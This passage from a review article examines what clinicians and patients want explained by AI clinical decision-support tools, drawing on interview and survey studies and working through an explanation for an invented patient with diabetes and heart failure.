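The AI experts whom Mingels interviewed thought the existing documents described limitations too vaguely, and the clinicians expected people to ignore disclaimers. Some experts suggested locking the software so that nobody could use it on patients outside its intended group. The clinicians were split on this. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests, and thought a clinician should decide whether the model applied.

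### How sure is it?

Clinicians in nearly every study asked for some measure of certainty, by which they can mean several things, including how well the model performs in general. Developers usually report this as the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. The clinicians in Mingels's study found the AUC hard to use. One said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be poor if its balance of sensitivity and specificity didn't suit the clinical question.

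An invented example shows why. Suppose that 100 of a practice's 1,000 patients will have an emergency admission next year. A model flags 80 of those 100 (a sensitivity of 80%) and correctly leaves out 720 of the other 900 (a specificity of 80%). Of the 260 patients it flags, 80 (31%) will be admitted. A GP can use that figure to decide whether it's worth calling in everyone on the list. The AUC alone can't provide that figure, because it doesn't depend on the practice's threshold or on how common admissions are. Clinicians also wanted someone to tell them when a model was good enough to act on, but neither they nor the experts agreed on how good it had to be.

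Explanation can also mean showing how sure the system is about a particular patient. Six of the 14 Australian clinicians raised certainty or possible bias in the prediction, and one doctor asked for confidence intervals as well as a score. AI experts in the Dutch interviews thought that such a range would reveal unusual patients for whom the model was unreliable. The confusion in Bussone and colleagues' study suggests that a percentage won't tell clinicians how sure the system is unless the display also makes clear what the figure refers to.

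An uncertain prediction can still be useful. In the sepsis study, a risk score near the middle of the range led some doctors to gather more information before deciding. One chose to give a small, quick dose of fluid and see how the patient responded. When the display showed no difference in outcome between two treatments, some doctors were reassured that either would be reasonable and followed their usual practice.

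### What are the alternatives?

Clinicians in 2015 wanted a differential diagnosis, and the equivalent in treatment decisions is seeing other treatment options. Sivaraman and colleagues observed how doctors responded to such options. For a man in his seventies with sepsis, all the AI displays mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, twelve considered giving a diuretic, and nine of them gave one. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered it.

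Mentioning an option had a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise because only a few doctors saw each display. It's unclear whether the mention helped. The patient's own doctors had decided to give no fluids and continue the drugs that support blood pressure, and the study didn't try to establish which plan was better.

The researchers also saw four instances of a doctor dropping a plan after learning that hardly any peers had chosen it for similar patients. Information about peers' choices is easy to understand, and it is reassuring when it matches the doctor's own choice, but a common treatment isn't necessarily a good one. Participants had more respect for what they called "true data", such as outcomes under each plan in a population they could identify.

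The clinicians didn't want to see every possible option. One complained about having to look at plans that no reasonable doctor would choose. Others were annoyed when the system had too little data on the plan they favoured. So the most useful contrastive explanation compares the options a clinician is already weighing, plus perhaps one they have overlooked.

Counterfactual explanations were less well received. Röber and colleagues showed their interviewees toy examples of feature importance scores, counterfactuals and a set of readable rules. Some thought counterfactuals gave more insight than a static list, but one objected that they described a different patient. Cause and effect was also a problem, because changing an input may alter the model's prediction without the same change helping the real patient.

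### What should I do now?

Mingels (2026) reanalysed the 16 Dutch interviews in November 2026, without interviewing any more clinicians, and concluded that the clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance they could act on. They wanted to know how to use an output within their existing work, whereas the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. In the original interviews, one expert admitted that developers often push the AUC as high as they can, and wondered whether they should build models that identify the patients likely to do worst or best.

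The Australian interviews give a better idea of what "actionable" means at the bedside. Ten of the 14 clinicians wanted data such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure. Length of stay was little help to them, because everyone knows that patients who stay longer have more complications. One nurse wanted the alert to name sepsis as the probable cause, rather than only point to a temperature or heart rate.

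Clinicians also need advice they can follow. Liu and colleagues describe a Chinese study of rural clinics in which the system kept suggesting laboratory tests and medicines that the clinics didn't have, and clinicians often ignored it. The system included what the ontology calls domain knowledge but not situational knowledge.

Even within one specialty, clinicians have different aims. One doctor in the sepsis study thought the risk of death was the right outcome to display, while another thought mostly about how to get patients off blood-pressure drugs. A display built around one doctor's aim would have seemed irrelevant to the other.

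Clinicians can want guidance for action without wanting instructions. A senior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that he or she would trust a system to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. In the sepsis study, doctors rarely accepted a plan that conflicted with their own assessment. They often adopted part of a recommendation and changed its timing or made that part depend on how the patient responded.

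### Can I defend the decision?

Mansi and Riedl avoided mentioning the law in their main questions to see whether physicians would bring it up, and several did. One said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability". That physician felt much more comfortable prescribing after speaking to the patient's specialist or documenting that they had read the specialist's notes. Another relied on similar consultations and had no idea how to document a decision that involved an AI recommendation.

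A third was uneasy about the software keeping a log. If a doctor rejects a recommendation because it conflicts with guidelines, a lawyer might later ask which guidelines the doctor meant and how well the doctor knew them. Physicians also weren't sure how to report errors in the software's output.

These worries lead physicians to ask for information that a feature attribution can't provide. A physician who expects to justify a prescription needs to know which guideline supports it, whether that guideline is current, and what the software records when someone accepts or overrides its advice. The display also has to show known risks. One physician said that if the system's reasoning left out a familiar risk of a drug, they would start to distrust everything else. In the invented case, the GP might well lose trust in a display that recommended the SGLT2 inhibitor without mentioning the risk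 of fluid loss for a patient on furosemide.

All 10 physicians worried that they or their colleagues would follow the system without thinking. Mansi and Riedl classify this as a legal concern because it could support a negligence claim, but it is at least as much a concern about patients. They also report that most of the physicians would disregard the system entirely if its recommendation conflicted with their own judgment, partly because following it might expose them to liability. If doctors do this in practice, the system loses much of its benefit because it can't correct their mistakes.

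Physicians often misjudge their legal liability, and policy changes do little to alter their perceptions, according to earlier research cited by Mansi and Riedl. The interviews therefore show what makes physicians anxious, not what a court would decide. Responsibility is also a moral concern. One clinician interviewed by Röber and colleagues said that you can trust a device and still find it hard to take responsibility for a decision that wasn't your own thought.

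Clinicians can also use an explanation to argue their case to other teams. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that predictions could become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over someone's intuition.

### What changes the need

Clinicians need more explanation for some decisions than for others. Six of the 14 Australian clinicians said the amount they needed depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. A nurse said that a recommendation about bed allocation needs little explanation, unlike a diagnosis of pneumonia that could be confused with chronic lung disease.

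Clinicians may also want less explanation when a guideline already covers the decision. Doctors in the sepsis study saw the first steps, such as starting antibiotics as soon as they suspected sepsis, as largely fixed by protocol, and wanted the system only to confirm that they were following it. How much fluid to give, and when to withdraw treatment as a patient recovers, depended much more on judgement (one doctor called their unit "an evidence-free zone"), and the doctors were open to new information on these decisions.

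The choice for the invented patient is clear at first, so a GP who knows the American guideline may need only one line naming it. Once the patient mentions her thrush, the guideline makes the choice less clear, and the GP has a reason to read more.

Urgency makes clinicians less willing to read explanations. Half of the Australian interviewees wanted them short and optional. Liu and colleagues report that clinicians in one study wanted to examine a system's logic only when its result surprised them. But time pressure also makes clinicians more likely to accept recommendations uncritically, and one physician in the legal study said that when work gets busy, it's tempting not to have to think. A short explanation for a hurried clinician therefore has to include anything that would make them stop and reconsider, such as an unusual feature or a missing test.

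When clinicians receive information also matters. Nine of the 10 physicians in the legal study would read the patient summary first, check their thinking against a medical algorithm, and look at the AI recommendation last. A doctor in the sepsis study likewise wanted to look through the case before anyone described the patient's condition.

Seniority is a common theme, but the evidence for it is thinner. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most for establishing trust in a new tool, particularly for junior staff, and matter less as users gain experience with it. This is plausible, but only two of the 14 clinicians said that experience changed the need for explanation. None of the 14 had used AI-based decision support, and the researchers interviewed each of them once. The decline over time is therefore a prediction, which the researchers support with an existing model of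 how trust develops. Paediatricians in a Dutch design study also expected some details to become less important, but thought that certainty and the evidence for and against a diagnosis would stay important.

The evidence on whether needs differ by profession is weaker still. The Australian study included equal numbers of doctors and nurses but did not compare their needs. The German home-care nurses whom Meske and colleagues interviewed wanted just the conclusion when they were busy, as did many doctors in other studies. Task and available time may explain more of the difference in needs than profession does.

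### Do clinicians want to know how the system works?

Clinicians disagree about what they want explained, seemingly because they have different views of their job. Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, interviewed 15 German medical students in their fourth or fifth year about two imaginary systems, one for surgery and one for kidney disease. All of them wanted scientific proof that a system benefits patients, but they disagreed on whether that was enough.

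Trial evidence was enough for one group of students. They reasoned that if trials show that doctors make fewer mistakes with the system, using it is the rational choice, even if a particular patient does badly. They wanted to know that a competent authority had checked the evidence, and to be able to tell patients about the risks. One admitted to not being very interested in how the system produced its benefit.

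The other group thought that a doctor must check each recommendation against the individual patient. For this, they wanted to know about the training data, the basics of machine learning and how the system had reached a given conclusion. One gave the example of a surgical system that marks the structures it has recognised before it proposes a cut, so that the surgeon can see whether it has mistaken one for another.

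The researchers constructed these two types from the interviews, and some participants combined them. The participants were also students, speaking in 2021 about systems they had never used. But practising clinicians divide in a similar way. Three of the eight who discussed trust with Röber and colleagues said that trust comes automatically once a device has been tested and approved, much as doctors trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works. Yet about half of that study's 11 interviewees brought up the model's background, such as its training data and validation, without being asked about it.

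Part of the disagreement is over what clinicians mean by transparency. To judge whether a model applies to the patient in front of them, many want to know whose data the developers trained it on and how they tested it. Far fewer ask how it works internally. This also reconciles Mingels's first analysis, in which clinicians asked for details of the training data, with the later reading that they care more about action than about technical transparency. The first study showed them technical documents, which probably encouraged technical requests.

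Most of Röber and colleagues' interviewees preferred feature importance scores to counterfactuals and rules because they could read the scores at a glance. Two said they already knew the method, which may have biased them. One interviewee found such a simple explanation almost "not believable" for a complex decision. Rules seemed more convincing, but too slow to read on the spot if there were many of them.

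### When explanations conflict

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output, and many researchers fear this will destroy clinicians' trust. Rahman and colleagues tested the idea with two patients whose deterioration the tool had correctly predicted. Two methods each listed three main factors behind the alert. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

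The clinicians were mostly untroubled. They would examine the patient either way, and six said or implied that an accurate prediction mattered more to them than an accurate explanation. One senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion, but also that information out of context could leave the doctor less certain. Two others had similar concerns about ambiguous factors.

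The reassuring result depends on how the researchers set up the test. Both alerts were correct, so participants didn't have to use the explanations to spot a false one. An alert also calls for much the same first step whatever caused it, whereas the reason for prescribing often determines the drug. If one explanation method attributed the SGLT2 recommendation to the invented patient's heart failure and another to her HbA1c, the GP would need to find out which reason, if either, the system had used, because high glucose alone could equally well justify a sulfonylurea.

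## What do patients want explained?

Patients mostly ask about the illness, the treatment and what they will have to do. They asked much the same things in the early 1990s, when the team behind OPADE, a European prescribing system that printed reports for patients, studied what people wanted to know about a prescription. *Generating recipient-centered explanations about drug prescription* (De Carolis, de Rosis and colleagues, 1996) draws on questionnaire studies of 243 people and of 73 nurses. The team also asked five hospital doctors to work through two cases each and explain the prescription in writing to the patient, a nurse and a colleague.

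The doctors and the patients had different priorities. Patients first wanted to know the diagnosis, in ordinary words, then its cause, and sometimes whether the doctor had ruled out something worse, such as leukaemia. They asked whether the drug would cure the illness or only relieve the pain. They asked most often about precautions: side effects, alcohol, driving, and interactions with contraceptives or aspirin. The doctors' texts didn't mention interactions or lifestyle changes, and many doctors skipped over side effects to avoid frightening the patient. Patients also asked what would happen if they didn't take the drug, what to do if they missed a dose, and whether there was an alternative.

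Nurses asked some of the same questions in more technical terms, along with practical ones, such as whether hospital policy allowed them to give the drug. To handle these differences, OPADE kept one tree of goals for an explanation (inform, persuade, instruct) and cut the branches that a particular reader didn't need. The prescriber could edit the text before handing it over. But the patient record listed only the patient's problems, not the reasoning that led from them to a particular drug, so OPADE could describe a prescription much better than it could explain why the doctor had chosen it.

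### Reasons in words they know

In *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied how patients react to a risk score. They interviewed 18 patients, eight health professionals and eight AI developers about a tool that estimates a pregnant patient's risk of depression after the birth. The tool recommends a mental health referral when the risk is above 30%.

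Patients generally wanted to see every factor behind the score, including those they could do nothing about. Participants suggested showing which factors raised the risk and which lowered it. The labels have to be understandable to patients, who may not recognize names taken straight from the record, such as "thyroid preparations" or "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting in pregnancy). Factors such as marital status and weight also need tactful wording.

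A full list of factors can help patients spot errors in their records, an advantage that didn't come up in the clinicians' requests in earlier studies. A patient's own knowledge of her history is often more accurate than her record. One health professional warned that charts are rarely kept up to date and expected people to wonder where an entry had come from. If the display shows only the factors a patient can change, she may never see the incorrect entry.

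The list doesn't explain what the score means, though. One patient imagined getting 100 and thinking "oh I passed". She also struggled to see why treatment started where it did, and asked about "those people in the middle". She needed to know how many people with her score become depressed, what happens above 30%, and why the treatment threshold is set where it is. Patients also feared that a prediction about their mental health could bring in child protective services. Feature attribution can't resolve that fear, so someone has to tell patients who will see the score and what those people may do with it.

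Patients ideally wanted to know how accurate the tool was for them individually. Developers can't measure that, because one person's outcome can't show whether a 30% risk estimate was right. The closest they can offer is how often the tool is right for similar patients, which is close to what clinicians mean when they ask whether a model fits their patient. One interviewee assumed that anything in her patient portal was accurate for her. That assumption could cause problems in the United States, where the 21st Century Cures Act requires organisations to give patients their electronic health information without delay. Patients may therefore see a score before anyone has discussed it with them.

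Most of the patients wanted a health professional to deliver the result, but most of the clinicians didn't feel qualified to do it and were short of time. An explanation for the patient therefore often has to help the clinician who will talk her through it. A few patients were happy to leave the score to their doctor. There were only 18 patients, and they were discussing one sensitive condition.

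Language models can do some of the work of putting medical information into plain language. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) tested Patiently AI, an app that uses GPT-4o to rewrite medical notes for adults, teenagers, children or carers. The app lowered the average reading level by about three American school grades, from 10.6 to 7.6, but by only 1.8 grades in the versions for adults. Of 270 ratings by 54 people recruited online, 70% favoured the app's version and 21% the original. Participants answered 98% of the factual questions correctly, but this can't show that the app improved understanding, because nobody answered the questions from the original note alone. Two thirds of the participants had been to university, and the notes were synthetic.

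The 15 reviewers, who included doctors, a pharmacist and four medical writers, raised a safety concern in 19 of their 150 assessments. Eight concerned simplification that played down a serious condition, and six concerned advice that wasn't in the original note. The output flagged most often was a reassuring explanation of falls, written for a carer. Lamb was the sole author and works for a medical-writing company, which is another reason for caution. Like OPADE, the app can give the reason for a treatment only if the clinician wrote it down.

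Patients' satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. DHInsights, a trade site, describes a study in which patients were more satisfied with AI-drafted replies to their messages than with doctors' replies. The AI drafts averaged 1,470 characters and the doctors' replies 254. Among the doctors' replies, longer ones were associated with higher satisfaction. Patients may have been responding partly to the impression that someone had made an effort for them.

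### Who has checked it?

Most patients can't test a model, so they look for signs that someone competent has. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) measured which signs matter most. In the study, 340 US patients saw labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The labels varied in eight kinds of information drawn from earlier interviews. Each participant saw 16 pairs of labels and chose the device they would trust more and the one they would rather use. These choices reveal more than a survey in which participants can rate everything "very important", because they had to trade one advantage against another.

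| Difference between the labels | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Checking by the patient's own clinician mentioned | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care mentioned | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Opt-in data sharing instead of opt-out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
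| Expert endorsement mentioned | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Testing on outside data instead of the developers' own | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The last row's effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The rows differ in kind, so the figures don't quite rank what patients want to know. Some labels mentioned regulatory approval and others didn't, but every label gave an accuracy figure, either good or bad. Participants who preferred the more accurate device were choosing a better device, so their choice doesn't show whether they cared more about seeing the figure.

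Patients' priorities also varied with age and health literacy. Checking by a clinician raised willingness to use the device by 30 points among people aged 55 or older and by 13 or 14 points among younger groups. High accuracy raised it by 21 points among people with high health literacy and by 8 among those with low. Explanations that rely on accuracy figures will therefore be least useful to patients who have the most trouble with health information. The sample was well educated (78% had at least a bachelor's degree), so the gap could matter more among patients in general.

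In a second experiment, participants rated one label at a time. They found most labels easy to read, but in 63% of the ratings they said they would still seek a second opinion. None of the eight kinds of information covered the reason for a particular alert, so a label can help someone decide whether to wear the watch but can't help her understand why it has detected an irregular heartbeat.

Outside checks may also explain a preference for simpler tools. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,185 US adults in the summer of 2024. Each participant read six scenarios, such as whether to have a lung biopsy, in which the recommendation was randomly assigned to come from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI. The odds of trusting rather than distrusting the recommendation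 were 41% lower with AI than with the calculator (odds ratio 0.59, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.69), and 35% higher with the doctor alone than with the calculator.

Yet when participants chose which approach they preferred, 46% to 54% picked the doctor with a calculator in five of the six scenarios, and only 18% to 21% picked the doctor with AI. In the depression scenario, the doctor alone was slightly ahead. The approach had less effect on whether participants intended to follow the advice. The odds of being likely rather than unlikely to follow it were 16% lower with AI than with the calculator.

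The researchers interpret this as a wish for support that is easy to understand. That may be right, but the answers partly reflect how the survey described the tools. It said that risk calculators are easy to explain because they use simple math, and that AI can't always explain its predictions. In the open comments about AI, 100 of 1,172 people raised accuracy and errors, and only 21 raised transparency. Each comment went into a single category, so some requests for transparency may have been counted under other categories, but few people seem to ask for it unprompted.

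### Do patients want to know that AI was involved?

Some patients don't want an explanation. Lagström, Krogsgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy*, ran six focus groups with 20 Danish patients who had undergone a colonoscopy in which AI marked possible polyps on a screen that they could also see. Many regarded the AI as one more tool. One compared it with a surgeon's knife and said that nobody asks who made the knife. Another would have liked the invitation to mention AI so that patients could decline it, but many saw no need for that choice.

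The groups agreed more on how much to tell patients than on whether to tell them. They thought the amount of information should be in proportion to the consequences. One patient thought five lines would be enough. To another, it mattered whether the AI affected what the doctor removed or led to unnecessary treatment. Some patients found that watching the screen prepared them for bad news, while others saw it as worrying information that they couldn't interpret. The study excluded patients whose colonoscopy had found a suspected cancer, who might have had more questions.

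Belgian patients with prostate cancer were similarly divided about a tool with larger consequences, software that would help decide whether a man needs a biopsy. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of them. Although 71% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, only 45% wanted it in their own care, another 45% were unsure, and the rest didn't want it. Of the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about losing human contact and about who would be accountable.

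In later interviews with 16 patients, one felt no need to know whether his physician had used AI, saying that he doesn't ask a plumber which tool he uses. Another wanted to know so he could tell that the opinion was the physician's own but influenced by AI. That is a good reason for disclosure, because a patient who seeks a second opinion needs to know whether the second doctor will rely on the same software. The people who felt no need to know mostly trusted their physician, and 86% of the surveyed patients thought that healthcare institutions gave the best quality of care. Patients with worse experiences may want to know more.

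Physicians were also split. Some thought disclosure was part of respecting a patient's autonomy, while others feared it would confuse a clear report or expose patients to false alarms. The American survey suggests that mentioning AI can reduce trust somewhat. If so, that is a poor reason not to mention it, since the trust would depend on the patient not finding out. Twelve of the 51 Belgian patients didn't know whether AI had played a part in their diagnosis. One simple remedy is to say, in the sentence that mentions AI, that a named clinician has checked the result, which was among the most persuasive items on the smartwatch labels. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, but were persuaded by human oversight.

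### Where patients and clinicians differ

Koshmanova and colleagues put similar questions to patients and to 11 physicians, which makes the comparison more direct than most. Both groups were uneasy about the software's knowledge, but their concerns differed. Patients asked where its information came from, who entered it and how anyone could tell that it was enough, while physicians asked about false positives, validation and reproducibility. One radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

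The Dutch clinicians in Mingels's interviews wanted details of the patients whose data had trained a model, while the American patients in the smartwatch study gave little weight to testing on outside data. This doesn't show that the issue is unimportant to patients, who may not realize that a label mentioning external validation addresses the question "Was this tested on people like me?"

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news summary, describes a study of explanations in clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. This finding deserves limited weight because it is known only from the summary. It is consistent with one clinician's complaint in Röber and colleagues' study that counterfactuals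 described a different patient, since a patient may hear the same explanation as advice about what to change.

Such explanations can also mislead patients about how to improve their health. *Imaginative Thought* gives the usual example of a bank customer who learns that the bank's software would have approved a loan that was $2,000 smaller. The customer can act on this because the software makes the decision, and a smaller request would change it. A health prediction does not decide the outcome in this way. If the invented patient learned that her estimated risk of admission would be 15% instead of 18% without the HbA1c result, she could easily conclude that better glucose control would cut her risk by three points, but the model's estimates are not a test of that effect.

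The timing of an explanation matters too. Two simulation experiments involved a patient whose diagnosis had to be reconsidered. The first compared explanations of the whole system with explanations of the particular diagnosis, and the second tested several forms of explanation in a similar scenario. Explanations raised satisfaction during re-diagnosis but had little effect before it, which suggests putting the most effort into explanation when the advice changes or treatment fails. Higher satisfaction doesn't mean participants understood more, though. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes a study with nearly 800 participants, reports that an articulate explanation of a wrong answer can mislead people, and that laypeople are more vulnerable to this than physicians.

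### Questions that current methods leave unanswered

Patients can reasonably ask many questions that the standard methods of explainable AI don't address. The questions from the 1990s make the gap easy to see:

| What patients asked | What an answer needs |
|---|---|
| What causes my illness? | Medical knowledge about the disease |
| Will the drug cure it or only relieve it? | Trial results and a statement of the aim |
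| What happens if I don't take it? | An estimate of the outcome without treatment |
| Is there an alternative? | A comparison of the options, including no drug |
| Can I drink alcohol or drive? | Drug information and facts about her life |
| What if I forget a dose? | Practical instructions |

Feature attributions answer none of these questions, and better versions of SHAP or LIME wouldn't either, because most of the questions aren't about the model's output. Counterfactual explanations come closest to answering one of them, "what happens if I don't take it?", but only if the system models the effect of treatment.

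It is fair to leave these questions to a doctor or a leaflet rather than expect a model to answer them. This division of labour becomes a problem only when a hospital installs an attribution display and believes that it has now explained the recommendation to the patient. De Carolis and colleagues also cite Diana Forsythe's study of migraine patients, in which she observed that patients rarely asked their doctors for explanations without being prompted. A patient's silence is therefore weak evidence that she has no questions.

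### Choosing together

In shared decision-making, the clinician and patient choose together, using the evidence and the patient's preferences. An explanation therefore has to justify the recommended option and set out the reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing for now, with the harms of each option given in the same form as its benefits.

An explanation also has to leave room for the patient's aims, because a recommendation already contains a judgement about what matters. When software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor based on the trials, the recommendation puts staying out of hospital ahead of avoiding infections, and the patient can't object to that judgement unless someone points it out. In the American survey, respondents asked for joint decisions in 99 of 1,182 comments about doctors, and one person was concerned that doctors "don't know what I need or want for my body".

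Patients need more than a list of options. A Belgian radiation oncologist said that patients can feel "completely lost" when asked to choose between two equally valid treatments. Some patients prefer to leave the choice to the physician. An explanation can help by linking each option to a consequence the patient can picture, and the clinician can still ask how much of the decision the patient wants to make.

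Patients clearly wanted a physician to be responsible for AI-supported recommendations. One told Koshmanova and colleagues, "There has to be a physician behind it." They forgave physicians' errors more readily than errors by AI, apparently because a physician can answer for a mistake. The physicians accepted this role but were uncomfortable with it because they don't control how the software works. For patients, a useful explanation can be short, covering who made the recommendation, who checked it and whom to call if something goes wrong.

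Disagreement between the clinician and the software is harder to explain. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) summarises an experiment in which people talked to a doctor played by a language model during a stress-management session. When an AI disagreed with the doctor, participants saw the doctor as lazier and less certain. The result may not apply to a GP whom someone has known for years, but it suggests why clinicians might prefer not to tell patients about a disagreement.

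It is better to tell the patient which fact or judgement makes the GP's recommendation differ from the software's. If the software lacked a fact, such as the invented patient's thrush, the GP can explain this in one sentence and will look attentive for doing so. If the GP and the software weighed the same facts differently, the patient's preferences may decide between the recommendations. If the GP can't explain the difference, that's worth admitting, and it's a good reason to ask a specialist. The same approach works when the patient brings a recommendation from a chatbot she used at home.

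### The invented patient's explanation

The invented patient has now told her GP about four episodes of thrush in a year. To weigh that against the benefit to her heart, she needs to know how likely the drug is to help her. The trials' 23% is a relative reduction, but she might take it to mean that the drug helps 23 people in every 100. Suppose that, without the drug, 20 in 100 people like her would die of cardiovascular causes or enter hospital with heart failure within two years. (The 20 is invented, and a real system would need an estimate from patients like her.) The hazard ratio of 0.77 would reduce this to 1 − 0.80^0.77, or about 16 in 100. About four people in 100 would benefit, 80 would have avoided both outcomes without the drug, and 16 would still die or enter hospital.

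Her written explanation might read:

> Our software suggested adding a tablet called an SGLT2 inhibitor to your metformin. Your GP has checked the suggestion and thinks it is a good option, but the software didn't know about your thrush. The main reason for the tablet is your heart failure. Out of 100 people like you, about 20 would go into hospital with heart failure or die of heart or blood vessel disease in the next two years without the tablet, and about 16 would with it. It also lowers your blood sugar, which is too high. The tablet puts sugar into your urine, which makes thrush more likely. In one trial, 6 or 7 in 100 people taking it had a genital infection, compared with about 2 in 100 on a dummy tablet. Your own chance is probably higher because you have had thrush four times this year, but we can't say how much higher. You could try this tablet and see how you get on. Another type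 of medicine, a GLP-1 drug, doesn't put sugar into your urine and may suit you, but we would need your weight and a heart scan result first. An older tablet, a sulfonylurea, would lower your blood sugar, but we have no good evidence that it would help your heart, and it can make your blood sugar drop too low. You could also stay on metformin alone while you think about it. How much would more thrush bother you, and what worries you most about your health? If you take the SGLT2 tablet, you may feel dizzy when you stand up, because you also take a water tablet. The nurse will check your blood pressure and kidneys after two weeks. If you are ill and can't eat, we would like you to call us about pausing the tablet. If thrush makes you want to stop taking it, we would like you to call us first, because stopping would also end the protection for your heart.

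The version for her GP began by contrasting the recommendation with a sulfonylurea, which the GP usually prescribes. That habit isn't relevant to her, so her explanation presents this older tablet as only one option among several. It also leaves out the HbA1c of 8.4%, the eGFR of 62 and the name of the American Diabetes Association. It uses "water tablet" instead of "furosemide" and replaces the relative reduction with two counts out of 100.

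The additions are the software's role in the advice and what it doesn't take into account, how large the infection risk is, the option of doing nothing yet, questions about her aims, and instructions for illness and infections. The GP already knew most of this or could look it up, but the patient might not have thought to ask.

Leaving out the test results is debatable, since the patients in Benda and colleagues' interviews generally wanted to see everything behind a score. A second page could list each fact the software used, with a plain label and the date it was recorded, so that the patient could correct any errors. The first page is already long for someone who reads with difficulty. The GP could go through the first two paragraphs with her in person, ask her to say in her own words what the tablet is for, and let her take the rest home before she decides.

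## How do sessions with clinicians and patients shape a system's design?

Designers have to turn the questions raised in interviews into things a user can see and click on. Researchers at Rensselaer and IBM, who also wrote the Explanation Ontology, published several stages of one attempt to do this, from a meeting with three diabetes specialists to a running prototype that predicts kidney disease.

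### The diabetes prototype

The three specialists discussed as a panel what they needed from software when they applied guideline recommendations to their patients. The team used that discussion to design a mock-up of a decision-support system for type 2 diabetes. Clinicians then did a cognitive walkthrough, working through a realistic case on the prototype and saying what they thought and needed at each step. The case was an atypical, complicated patient, which was a sensible choice because a specialist has little to explain about a textbook patient.

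The panel's discussion shaped the screens directly. According to *Explanation Ontology in Action*, the team put explanations on several of them before the walkthrough, to answer questions that clinicians would want answered. A clinician could see the guideline reasoning behind a suggested drug, compare drugs, or change a fact about the patient on the treatment-planning screen. Chari and colleagues also link each explanation to a stage of the clinician's work:

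| Stage of work | What the design provides | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning treatment | The guideline steps that led to the drug | Trace-based |
| Critiquing a plan | References to studies that support the drug | Scientific |
| Differential diagnosis | A sense of which drug the system recommends most strongly | Contrastive |
| Not tied to one stage | Patient details that the clinician can add or edit, with the new recommendation | Counterfactual |

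The stages come from an existing model of medical reasoning, in which a doctor picks out the relevant findings, ranks the possible diagnoses or treatments, works out what each would predict, and then chooses one or asks for more information. Sorting explanations by stage helps a designer decide where each one belongs as well as what it contains, but it is easy to assign an explanation to the wrong stage. The paper's text places drug comparisons under diagnosis, while its coded example ("Why Drug B over Drug A?") is under treatment planning, which is surely right. A designer who followed the text would put the comparison on the wrong screen.

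During the walkthrough, clinicians invoked reasons or explanations 43 times. Reports of the work differ on which types were most common. A poster lists contrastive, contextual and counterfactual explanations, while the ontology paper states that clinicians needed everyday and contextual explanations more than half the time.

Overlap between the types may account for some of this. If a doctor says "I wouldn't use that one, with her kidneys", one researcher could file the remark as contrastive and another as contextual. With only 43 remarks, a few such choices would change the order. The mock-up also influenced the counts because it already offered comparisons and editable facts, which encouraged clinicians to use contrastive and counterfactual explanations. A team deciding what to build first shouldn't rely on either ranking, although both support building contextual explanations.

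The clinicians supplied the everyday explanations themselves, using clinical pearls, the practical lessons of experience. One pearl might be that when a patient's HbA1c jumps for no clear reason, the doctor should first ask whether they are still taking their tablets. A program that only compares test results with guideline thresholds would go straight to suggesting another drug. Designers can collect pearls from specialists, or give clinicians somewhere to record their own reasons beside the system's. Someone has to check the collected pearls, since doctors also learn things from experience that trials later disprove.

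Gruen, Chari and colleagues (2021), in *Designing for AI Explainability in Clinical Context*, see explanation as two-way communication between the user and the software. Most research treats explanations as a way to help people trust AI to the right degree, but this team also valued them for improving a clinician's understanding of the patient, the disease or the system. They concluded that their approach reveals needs while designers are still working on the system.

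### From a question to a feature

The team wrote its method down as a protocol that other designers could follow. Suppose that the invented patient's GP asks, "How did the software get from her record to this drug?" The protocol would handle the question as follows:

1. Run a study with users and list the questions they ask. The GP's question goes on the list.
2. Match each question to a type of explanation. This one calls for a trace-based explanation.
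3. Decide which explanations the system will include.
4. List the components that each explanation needs. A trace needs a stored record of the steps and the recommendation they led to.
5. Plan where each component will come from. Here it is the program that checks guideline rules against the record, so that program has to save every rule it applies.
6. Write the explanation in the ontology's formal terms, so that software can tell when a component is missing.

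The finished trace might show that the record lists type 2 diabetes and heart failure, and that the guideline recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for such patients whatever their HbA1c. The trace would not include the patient's HbA1c of 8.4%. A GP who had assumed that high glucose prompted the advice would learn that it hadn't.

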